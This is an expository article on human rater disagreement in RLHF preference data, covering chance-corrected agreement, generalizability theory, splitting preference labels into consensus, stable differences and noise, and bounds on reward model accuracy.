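# Rater disagreement, agreement ceilings and what reward model accuracy can show

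## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and record which is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it became a standard way to train chat models.

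Two people comparing the same pair of answers commonly make the same choice only 70 to 80% of the time, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, some from differences in taste, and some from questions that people interpret differently. The mix of causes matters because a reward model learns from the recorded choices, whatever the reasons for them.

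### Collecting preference labels

A rater (many papers say "annotator" or "labeler") reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The recorded choice is a preference label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, and few people would disagree with this label. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies an online textbook on RLHF, offers a harder case. The rater has to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, although no fact determines which is better.

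Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one response over the other. *Preference Data*, in Lambert's textbook, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Most developers then keep only which response the rater preferred, so slight and strong preferences become the same training label. The label is also relative, so the preferred response can be wrong if the rater thought the other was worse.

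The ways developers save money on preference labels affect what anyone can later learn about disagreement. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked a rater to rank four to nine responses at once, then split the ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are far from independent, since misreading one response can spoil up to eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate observations, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training.

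They also had only one person label most comparisons. A single label doesn't show whether another rater would have chosen differently, so measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same set of pairs. Some projects do this for every pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports and kept the majority label.

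The usual training record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but does not identify the rater. Outsiders can seldom recover that information, because companies buy most of this data under contract and publish little of it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preference data.

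### Fitting and scoring a reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and gives back one number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a score. They connect scores to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

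P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and the zero point is arbitrary. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, in practice by maximizing the average logarithm of their probabilities.

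Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of responses and seven prefer A. Training maximizes 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The maximum is at p = 0.7, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points for A. The result is the same whether seven raters firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or all ten are unsure and would each pick A 70% of the time. The standard reward model, called a pooled reward model, gives each response one score and has no information about who rated it.

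To test a reward model, developers hold back some labeled pairs and measure how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. That share is its accuracy, and random guessing would get about 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy, and evaluators often leave out ties. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. A proprietary model was right on 87.5% of the mathematics pairs but only 73.9% of the coding pairs. A public model got 70.8% and 57.3% on the same pairs. Accuracy therefore depends on the set of pairs as well as the model. It also depends on whose choice counts as correct, since one rater's label can differ from the majority label.

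Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers ultimately want a better language model, and a reward model that classifies pairs well does not guarantee one.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over every pair of raters, so a 2–1 split counts as one-third agreement. For preference labels, this average estimates different-rater agreement (A), the probability that two randomly drawn raters choose the same response. Same-rater agreement is the probability that one rater repeats a choice on seeing the same pair of responses again, and measuring it requires showing raters the same pair twice.

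Raw figures from different studies don't compare well. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons. Fewer options mean more agreement by luck. So does a lopsided distribution: if 95% of items belong in one category and two raters assign labels at random in those proportions, they will agree 90.5% of the time. The common remedy is to ask what share of the agreement available beyond chance the raters achieved:

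(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement coefficients equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater chooses each label. Krippendorff's alpha pools all raters' labels and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits datasets in which each rater has seen only a fraction of the pairs.

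*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) illustrates both with a small example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories. In this section, each item stands for a pair of responses, and each category for a vote for response A or response B.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | A |
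| Owen | B | B | B | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |

Meg and Owen agree on pairs 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so raw agreement is 60%. Meg votes A eight times in ten and Owen six times in ten. Two people who voted A at those rates but ignored the responses would both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so they would agree with probability 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

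Alpha uses the pool of all twenty votes, which has fourteen As and six Bs. Two votes drawn at random from that pool differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. On either measure, 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

In preference data, "A" and "B" are often just positions on a screen. If the software shuffles the order, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and the corrected figure is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Lv and colleagues report raw agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.428, which matches this formula exactly. For balanced two-way choices, then, the correction puts the same information on another scale.

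Correcting for chance helps when the number of options varies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers made four-way choices and agreed with one another about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose between two summaries and matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement on the four-way task and 50% on the two-way one, so the corrected figures are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

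Allowing ties also affects measured agreement. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Alpha for the remaining five was 0.47, and in 63% of their disagreements one rater called a tie while the other picked an answer. When two raters both picked an answer, kappa averaged 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the answers differed enough to choose between them. The 0.68 is not an estimate of agreement under forced choice, because the answer pairs on which both raters made a choice are probably the easier ones. Forcing a choice turns every tie into a vote, and some of those votes may be close to random.

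The choice of pairs affects agreement at least as much. In the summarization study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons up to about 85%. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports so that their experts compared only good ones, which makes the training data useful and presumably lowers agreement. Corrected agreement still varied by subject, from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law and regulation. High agreement doesn't prove quality, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out.

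### The InstructGPT figures

Much of the discussion of a ceiling on reward model accuracy goes back to figures in the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, choosing them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), which the paper later rounds to "about 73%".

The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy in a separate experiment. They split the raters into five groups, trained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time (± 0.4) and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time (± 0.9).

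The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the model agreed with them 72.4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used the model's accuracy figures as evidence that it generalized to raters it had not learned from, not that it had reached its limit. Readers could easily infer such a limit from the similar rates, because a model that predicts a rater's choice as well as another person can would seem to have learned everything there was to learn, with its remaining errors reflecting the raters' disagreements.

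Lv and colleagues later made this inference explicitly, calling their experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on those labels. Their system reached 65.68%, and they attribute most of its remaining error to pairs that really are ambiguous.

For the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of raters, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This complicates the reading that agreement sets the limit, because it isn't obvious whose agreement should set it. It also isn't obvious that the rate at which two people agree measures how well a model could match one of them, or match a majority of three, which is the label that Lv and colleagues used.

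### Three views of disagreement

How researchers handle rater disagreement depends on what they think causes it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in standard practice: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when raters differ. Researchers who accept all three treat disagreement as error and average it out. Those who doubt the third see real differences between people and want reward models to represent them. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. Some raters may have no preference to report, or may understand "helpful" in different ways, in which case the measurement needs to be fixed before anyone averages the labels or models the differences. Evidence can settle at least part of this dispute by showing how much of the variation in judgments comes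 from the responses, how much comes from stable differences between raters, and how much does not recur when the same person judges again. It also bears on how to interpret a reward model's accuracy relative to an agreement ceiling, and on whether rater-aware reward models, which represent differences between raters, predict people's choices better than pooled ones do.

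## Splitting preference judgments into their sources

Schools had this problem long before AI companies did. An essay's mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner, and the same examiner might give a different mark a week later. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a mark as a true score plus a single error term. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) showed how to divide that error by cause. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls the book the "initial, defining treatment" of generalizability theory. Researchers still use Brennan's longer account from 2001.

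Examiners are trying to measure students, so differences between examiners are a source of error. The theory also applies to preference data, with responses in place of students and raters in place of examiners.

### The parts of a rating

Ratings are easier to split than choices, so suppose for now that raters score each response from 1 to 7. Each score is a sum of seven parts:

rating = mean + prompt + response + rater + prompt-by-rater + rater-by-response + residual

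The mean is the average score over all prompts, responses and raters. The prompt term is how far responses to this prompt tend to score above or below that average. Almost any answer to an easy factual question, for example, may score well. Each response belongs to one prompt, so the response term is how far raters in general score this response above or below other responses to the same prompt.

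The rater term is a rater's overall severity; some people rarely give a 7. The prompt-by-rater term is a rater's extra severity or generosity on one prompt. For example, someone bored by light verse may mark down every response to a prompt that asks for a poem about a goldfish. The rater-by-response interaction is a rater's stable liking for one response, beyond what their severity and other people's opinion of it would predict. The residual is the part of the score that would not recur if the same rater scored the same response again, such as the effect of a misread line or a bad mood.

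The rater-by-response interaction includes tastes that follow a simple rule as well as odd quirks. For example, a rater who likes short answers judges the short response to every prompt more favorably and the long one less favorably. An unusual reading of the instructions also belongs to the interaction if it changes which response the rater thinks is better.

The variance of each term other than the mean is its variance component. Brennan offers a thought experiment in which every possible rater scores every possible response many times. Averaging all the scores for one response would remove the effects of the raters' tastes and the noise. The variance of those averages among responses to the same prompt is the response component. The components add up to the total variance because the terms are uncorrelated, which follows largely from defining each term as a departure from an average.

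*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module, uses an invented example to show how to read such numbers. Students write essays on several topics, and several raters mark them. The component for students is 0.25, for topics 0.06 and for raters 0.02, so topics differ in difficulty much more than raters differ in severity. The student-by-topic component is 0.15 and the student-by-rater component is 0.04, so a student's rank depends far more on the topic than on the rater. The residual is 0.12.

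### What a comparison cancels

Now one rater scores two responses to the same prompt, and we subtract one score from the other. The made-up scores below are for the two goldfish poems from Lambert's lecture.

| Part of the rating | Poem A | Poem B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Prompt | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Response | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Rater | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Prompt-by-rater | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
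| Rater-by-response | −0.5 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Residual | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Rating | 3.3 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

The mean, the prompt, the rater's severity and the rater's boredom with light verse are the same for both poems, so they cancel. Raters in general would put poem A ahead by 0.8 points. This rater's taste moves the gap 1.1 points toward poem B, and passing noise moves it 0.2 points back toward poem A, so the rater picks poem B by 0.1 points.

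When two responses appear side by side, a rater may also have a position bias, such as a lean toward the left one. A pairwise choice therefore depends on the difference in general opinion, the difference in the rater's stable liking, the residual and any position bias. Shuffling the sides each time a pair is shown stops the bias from favoring either response in the long run, though the bias can still affect individual choices. Without shuffling, it can be hard to notice, because a rater who always picks the left response looks perfectly consistent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists position bias among the systematic biases that reliability analysis misses.

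Differences in raters' severity, or overall strictness, can be a large source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences in severity made up 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. Having the judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt would have removed the effect of severity, but a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is safe.

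Rater severity cancels only if the same rater judges both responses. If one person scores poem A and another scores poem B, the difference between their scores still includes the difference in their severity. The cancellation also depends on treating a comparison as two separate scores and a subtraction, which is a simplification. A rater who sees both responses together may spot a factual error in one only because the other contradicts it.

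### How well an average reflects the response

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of variance in an averaged judgment that comes from the thing measured, here the response. If n raters each score a response k times, then

G = response / (response + interaction/n + residual/(n × k))

where each word stands for that variance component. Averaging divides a component by the number of independent draws that go into the average. Ten raters bring ten sets of tastes and ten doses of noise. One rater asked ten times brings ten doses of noise but only one set of tastes.

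Suppose the components are 0.30 for the response, 0.30 for the rater-by-response interaction and 0.40 for the residual. A single score from one rater has a G of 0.30. Averaging three raters raises G to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.133), or 0.56, and averaging ten raises it to 0.81. Asking one rater ten times gives a G of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.30 + 0.04), or 0.47, which is lower than asking three raters once. More repeats can't raise it above 0.50, because they don't reduce the interaction component.

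Ten scores can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Raters | Scores from each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.47 |

The same figures hold for differences between two responses. Subtracting one score from another doubles all three components, which leaves their shares unchanged.

Severity does not appear in the formula, because a rater who scores everything lower doesn't change how the responses rank. Brennan describes a second coefficient, the index of dependability, which also counts severity and question difficulty as error. It suits uses where the absolute score matters, such as deciding who passes an exam. For the essays, with three topics and two raters, G is 0.74 and the index is 0.68. G is the right coefficient for preference labels, because pairwise comparison removes severity.

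Classical test theory has a shortcut for this kind of calculation, the Spearman–Brown formula. In the form given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), it turns the reliability of one measurement, ρ, into the reliability of k of them:

ρ(k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.30 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.81. This is correct for ten different raters but much too high for one rater asked ten times, because the formula divides all of the error by ten, including the part that asking the same rater again doesn't reduce.

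Brennan shows the same mistake in real data from a California science assessment, in which students did five practical tasks and three raters marked each one. Different students did well on different tasks. The student-by-task variance component was 0.493, against 0.298 for students' overall ability, while raters hardly differed. With five tasks and one rater, G was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for twice as many marks, but adding a second rater raised G only to 0.72, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, which more raters don't reduce.

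The mistake is tempting with machine raters because repeat runs cost so little. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes a simulated case where three language models score 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the scoring instructions. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But G is only 0.74 for generalizing from a single run to other suitable models and wordings. The largest source of error is that the models disagree about which requests are better. Using five runs of the same model and wording raises G to 0.78, while using one run from each of three models raises it to 0.87.

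A high G doesn't mean the raters are right. Kishore also built a bias toward longer texts into the simulated models, of about 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. Because all the models shared this bias, it raised the response component and therefore G, and the agreement statistics did not reveal it. In preference data, the response component likewise captures whatever raters generally favor, which could include a confident tone as well as a correct answer.

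### Raters in general, or these raters

Whether 0.47 is a poor result depends on whose opinion the scores should represent. Often the raters stand in for a larger population whose opinion the developer wants to know. The theory then treats the raters as random, as the calculations above do. If the developer cares only about these particular raters, the theory treats them as fixed, and the interaction, which reflects their stable tastes, counts as signal instead of error.

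For one fixed rater asked ten times, G becomes (0.30 + 0.30)/(0.30 + 0.30 + 0.04), or 0.94. The same ten scores are an excellent guide to what this person thinks of the response, but a poor guide to what people in general think. A company tuning an assistant to a single user would care about this higher figure, while one building an assistant for the public would care about the lower one.

A practical way to decide what to treat as fixed is to ask what would stay the same if someone repeated the study. One of Brennan's imaginary investigators would use new raters but keep the same three essay topics. Fixing the topics raises G from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can no longer draw conclusions about how students would do on other topics. Treating raters as fixed likewise limits the conclusions to those raters, so a high G for a fixed panel can't support a claim about the public.

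Researchers who use language models as judges disagree about whether to treat the models as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed, arguing that people usually choose them deliberately. Kishore recommends treating them as random when the conclusion is about capable models in general. In the simulated data, averaging over four wordings and three models gives a G of 0.93 for conclusions about models in general (random) and 0.98 for conclusions about those three models only (fixed).

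The choice of judge also matters more as a dataset grows. Messing found that the usual 95% confidence intervals, which ignore this choice, contain the true value less often as the number of items rises. More items narrow the interval without reducing the error from using one judge. Similarly, if one person labels every pair in a preference dataset, adding pairs gives a more precise estimate of that person's taste but doesn't make the labels more representative of other people's preferences.

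Even with random raters, Brennan leaves it to the investigator to decide which population they represent. One investigator might accept college instructors with a PhD in English, while another might want high school teachers. The variance components can differ between such groups. Ouyang and colleagues' screened and unscreened raters agreed among themselves at different rates, so a split of the variance for one group would not have fitted the other.

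Consistency depends on the conditions of measurement as well as on the people. Brennan reanalyzes a study in which 40 people had three blood pressure readings in a laboratory, three at home and three at work. A single systolic reading had a dependability of 0.84 in the laboratory but only 0.38 at home, mostly because home readings varied far more from one to the next. A rater could easily be less consistent when hurrying through a queue of tasks than when working carefully in an office, and then a residual measured in one setting would be a poor guide to the other.

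### Studies that can estimate the components

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates variance components. A decision study, or D-study, uses those estimates to plan how many raters or repeats to pay for, as in the table of ten scores.

The components are estimated from the covariances between scores. After removing severity and the prompt terms, two raters' scores for the same response share only the response term, so their covariance is the response component, 0.30 in the worked example. Two scores from the same rater for the same response also share the interaction, so their covariance is 0.60. The total variance is 1.00, which leaves 0.40 for the residual. In practice, researchers usually use analysis of variance. They calculate the variance of the response averages and of the rater averages, express the expected value of each in terms of the components, and solve the equations.

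If no rater sees the same thing twice, the study can't estimate the covariance of 0.60. It can still show that the interaction and the residual add up to 0.70, but not how much each contributes. Adding more raters or responses doesn't separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem for models answering test questions. With one attempt per question, an unusual strength on that question looks the same as a lucky guess.

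In a crossed design, every rater judges every response, while in a nested design each prompt has its own raters. Brennan prefers crossed designs for a G-study because nesting merges variance components. If each essay topic has different raters, nobody can separate a rater's general severity from severity on that topic, or a rater's liking for a particular student's work from the residual.

A nested design can be better for collecting the scores an organization will use. With three topics and two raters per topic, Brennan's crossed design has a G of 0.74 and the nested one 0.76. The nested design uses six raters instead of two, so their individual preferences average out more. A developer might therefore have a group of raters all judge the same small set of pairs, with some pairs shown twice, to estimate the variance components, and then spread the rest of the work over as many people as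 possible.

Most preference datasets, including InstructGPT's, have only the second part, so nobody can tell whether a given choice came from general opinion, one person's taste or a mistake.

A G-study also needs a fair number of raters to estimate how much raters vary. In Kishore's simulation, the component for differences in severity between models is 0.077, but with three models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the residual, which is estimated from thousands of scores, runs from 0.104 to 0.112.

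### What forced choices leave open

Preference data usually records only which response won, not a score for each, so it already lacks much of this information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what information remains when the labels are also anonymous.

Take one pair of responses, A and B. Each rater has a stable tendency on the pair: if the rater could judge it many times, some answers would favor A, some would favor B, and some might be "no preference". Count these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and let m be the rater's average. Three quantities then describe the pair:

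- μ is the average of m over all raters, and measures how far general opinion leans toward A.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, and measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of judgments in which the rater has no preference.

An interface that forces a choice turns each 0 into a vote for A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters break these ties like a fair coin. The chance that a randomly drawn rater votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous votes therefore reveal μ and say nothing more about τ and α than that they satisfy two conditions:

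α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination within those limits produces the same votes. For example, if a pair splits raters 50–50 (μ = 0), half the raters may firmly prefer A and the other half B (τ = 1). Alternatively, all the raters may have weak preferences that change from one moment to the next (τ = α = 0), or none may have a preference (α = 1).

The pair from the previous section, on which seven raters in ten chose A, has the same ambiguity. Its μ is 0.4. If 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, τ is 0.84. If every rater picks A 70% of the time, τ is 0. If 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and guess, half of the guesses go to A, which again brings its total to 70%, but τ is 0.24.

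Collecting more votes can't distinguish between explanations of disagreement that produce the same votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that for any two such explanations, a test based on votes alone will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however large the sample. The difference matters because wavering raters call for averaging, while firm camps may need to be modeled, and raters with no preference may need to be asked a different question.

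Two changes to data collection make it possible to estimate τ and α. Showing raters the same pair again gives τ, because same-rater agreement exceeds different-rater agreement by exactly τ/2. Letting raters abstain gives α, the share who do so. Neither change can replace the other. Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations with up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 judgments with an abstain option for each pair. Rules that used only forced choices picked the right treatment about as often as chance. Repeats helped detect firm opposing camps and abstentions helped detect missing preferences, but only rules that used both reliably distinguished all three cases.

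Doing this for individual pairs could be very expensive. Saravanan and colleagues also give a formula for how many raters are enough to guarantee a given chance of getting the right answer. For a single pair with the values in their simulations, a 95% chance requires about 9,000 raters, each judging the pair twice. Far fewer may be enough, since the formula covers the worst case, but no developer is likely to collect even hundreds of repeats for each pair. Averages over a whole dataset are much cheaper to estimate, because every repeated pair contributes to the same few numbers.

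The fair coin is also a strong assumption. If raters with no preference always click the left response, and A is always on the left, a pair on which nobody has a preference looks like a unanimous win for A. Saravanan and colleagues show that when ties lean toward one side by an unknown amount, even μ can't be determined from the votes. Randomizing which response appears on the left fixes this, because a habit of clicking left then favors A and B equally often. The software has to randomize separately for every rater and every repeat. If all raters see A on the left, their shared habit looks like consensus, and if one rater sees the same order twice, the habit looks like a stable preference.

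### Dividing the variance of preference labels

The averages needed are the two agreement rates. In each pair, toss a coin to decide which response to call A, and record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Over the whole dataset the labels average zero, so their variance is 1. With m and μ defined as before, each label is a sum of three parts:

label = μ + (m − μ) + (label − m)

A rater's preference judgment on a pair of responses splits into the consensus on that pair, the rater's stable difference from the consensus, and a residual.

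To find their variances, multiply two labels for the same pair. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so its average is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, or twice the agreement rate minus 1. Two different raters have only μ in common, so their average product is the average of μ², which is the variance of the consensus part. Two labels from the same rater have m in common, so their average product is the average of m², which is the consensus and the stable difference together. Writing A for different-rater agreement and S for same-rater agreement:

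consensus = 2A − 1

stable rater difference = 2(S − A)

residual = 2(1 − S)

The three parts add up to 1. If different raters agree 73% of the time and the same rater repeats a choice 85% of the time, the consensus accounts for 0.46 of the variance, stable differences between raters for 0.24 and the residual for 0.30.

The consensus share equals chance-corrected agreement for balanced two-way choices. Lv and colleagues' kappa of 0.428 therefore means the consensus explains about 43% of the variance in a single expert's labels. The consensus share is also the G of one label when raters are random. For a fixed rater, the stable difference also counts as signal, which raises G in the example to 0.70.

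Both agreement rates have to come from the same kinds of pairs and the same population of raters. If A comes from one study and S from another, S could be smaller than A, which would make the stable difference negative.

The derivation also requires each repeat to be a fresh judgment, but a rater who recognizes the pair may just give the same answer again. Suppose raters judging afresh would repeat their choice 80% of the time, but on a quarter of the repeats they remember their earlier choice and stick to it. Measured same-rater agreement is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.85. The calculation gives 0.24 for stable differences and 0.30 for the residual, when the correct figures are 0.14 and 0.40. The consensus share is unaffected, since it depends only on agreement between different raters. A longer gap between showings reduces the problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds,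 and a real change of mind counts as residual.

The shares also depend on whether a study records choices or scores. In the worked example with ratings, the consensus was 0.30, stable differences were 0.30 and the residual was 0.40. If the terms follow normal distributions and each rater picks the response with the higher score, different raters will agree about 60% of the time and the same rater will repeat a choice about 70% of the time. Splitting those choices gives 0.19 for the consensus, 0.22 for stable differences and 0.59 for the residual. The residual grows even though the raters are no more erratic, because a forced choice discards the size of each preference and a little noise can reverse the choice when the two scores are close. A residual of 0.59 from choices and one of 0.40 from ratings can therefore come from the same raters, so results from studies that use different kinds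 of judgment need converting to a common scale before comparison.

Even a well-measured split doesn't fully explain why raters disagree. Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may come from different values, different criteria or different understandings of the task. In all three cases raters would repeat their choices, which adds to the stable share. The residual also combines raters who have no preference and guess with careless raters who don't read the responses, since both will change their answers on half of the repeats. An abstain option can identify some of these cases if raters are willing to use it.

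## What an agreement rate implies for the best possible accuracy

InstructGPT's raters chose the same response about 73% of the time. A model can match a rater more often than that, because it can always pick the response that most people prefer, while a randomly chosen rater will sometimes prefer the other one.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of raters would choose response A from a pair. Two randomly drawn raters both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

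agreement on the pair = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor has to name one response. If it names A, it matches a random rater with probability p, and if it names B, with probability 1 − p. Its best possible accuracy is therefore

ceiling on the pair = the larger of p and 1 − p

| Raters who prefer the more popular response | Two raters agree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
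| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 80% of raters prefer A, a predictor that picks A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, while a second rater agrees with that rater only 68% of the time. The second rater does worse because there is a one-in-five chance that they prefer B, which puts them at odds with most raters.

The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of the ceilings on its pairs. Statisticians usually express the same thing as the lowest possible error rate, or Bayes error, which for two-way choices is the average share of raters in the minority. Different-rater agreement (A) doesn't fix this average, but it does limit it:

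A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lowest possible ceiling is the agreement rate, A. The ceiling is between 0.60 and 0.72 when A is 0.60, between 0.73 and 0.84 when A is 0.73, and between 0.80 and 0.89 when A is 0.80.

The proof uses μ = 2p − 1, the lean of general opinion on a pair. Agreement on the pair is (1 + μ²)/2 and the ceiling is (1 + |μ|)/2. Since |μ| is at most 1, μ² is no larger than |μ|, so the ceiling is never below agreement. The average of μ² is 2A − 1, the consensus share of the variance. The average of |μ| can't exceed the square root of that share, which gives the upper limit.

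The ceiling is at the low end of the range, 0.73, if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, because the best predictor then gets all of the unanimous pairs right and half of the others. It is at the high end, 0.84, if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair. Real datasets presumably fall in between. For example, if raters split 95 to 5 on 40% of pairs and about 74 to 26 on the rest, the agreement rate A is still 0.73 and the ceiling is 0.82.

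Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the supposed limit with simulated raters. Each item had a number x, and two raters independently labeled it positive with a probability that rose with x. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels then predicted labels for 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the raters' chance-corrected agreement with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's agreement with them averaged about 0.35. This is consistent with the formula, which puts the best possible chance-corrected score between 0.16 and √0.16, or 0.40.

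When Richie and colleagues hid from the model a second number that mattered enough to the raters, the model did worse than the raters did with each other. A ceiling describes the best possible predictor, and a real model may miss something that people notice. But Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 language-processing systems that had exceeded the supposed limit set by agreement between raters.

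### The label that counts as correct

The ceiling also depends on the label used for scoring. Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer A and a model picks A. The model matches the label of one random rater 80% of the time. It matches the majority label of three raters whenever at least two of them prefer A, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. It matches the majority label of five raters about 94% of the time. The model picks A in all three cases, but its score rises because a larger panel is less likely to produce a label that most raters would reject.

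A larger panel doesn't raise the ceiling on evenly split pairs, because its majority label is still random. With A = 0.73, the ceiling is therefore anywhere from 0.73 to 0.93 against a majority of three, and from 0.73 to 0.97 against a majority of five. Collecting more labels on each test pair can raise the ceiling a lot if most pairs have a clear favorite, but not at all if all the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs.

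A model can look better than people when it is scored against their majority and they are scored against one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, and two of them gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average. An AI judge matched their majority score 67.9% of the time. It is fairer to compare the judge with each person, as the people were compared with one another. On weighted kappa, which penalizes larger differences more, the judge got 0.53 to 0.58 against each of the four people, who averaged 0.53 with one another. Against the majority it got 0.73, which was higher than any two people got with each other. The individual comparisons support the paper's more modest conclusion that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the scores more reliable.

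### What the predictor knows

All these ceilings are for a predictor that doesn't know who is choosing. If it knows the rater, it can predict that person's usual choice instead of the popular one. The same reasoning then applies to same-rater agreement (S):

S ≤ ceiling for a known rater ≤ (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2

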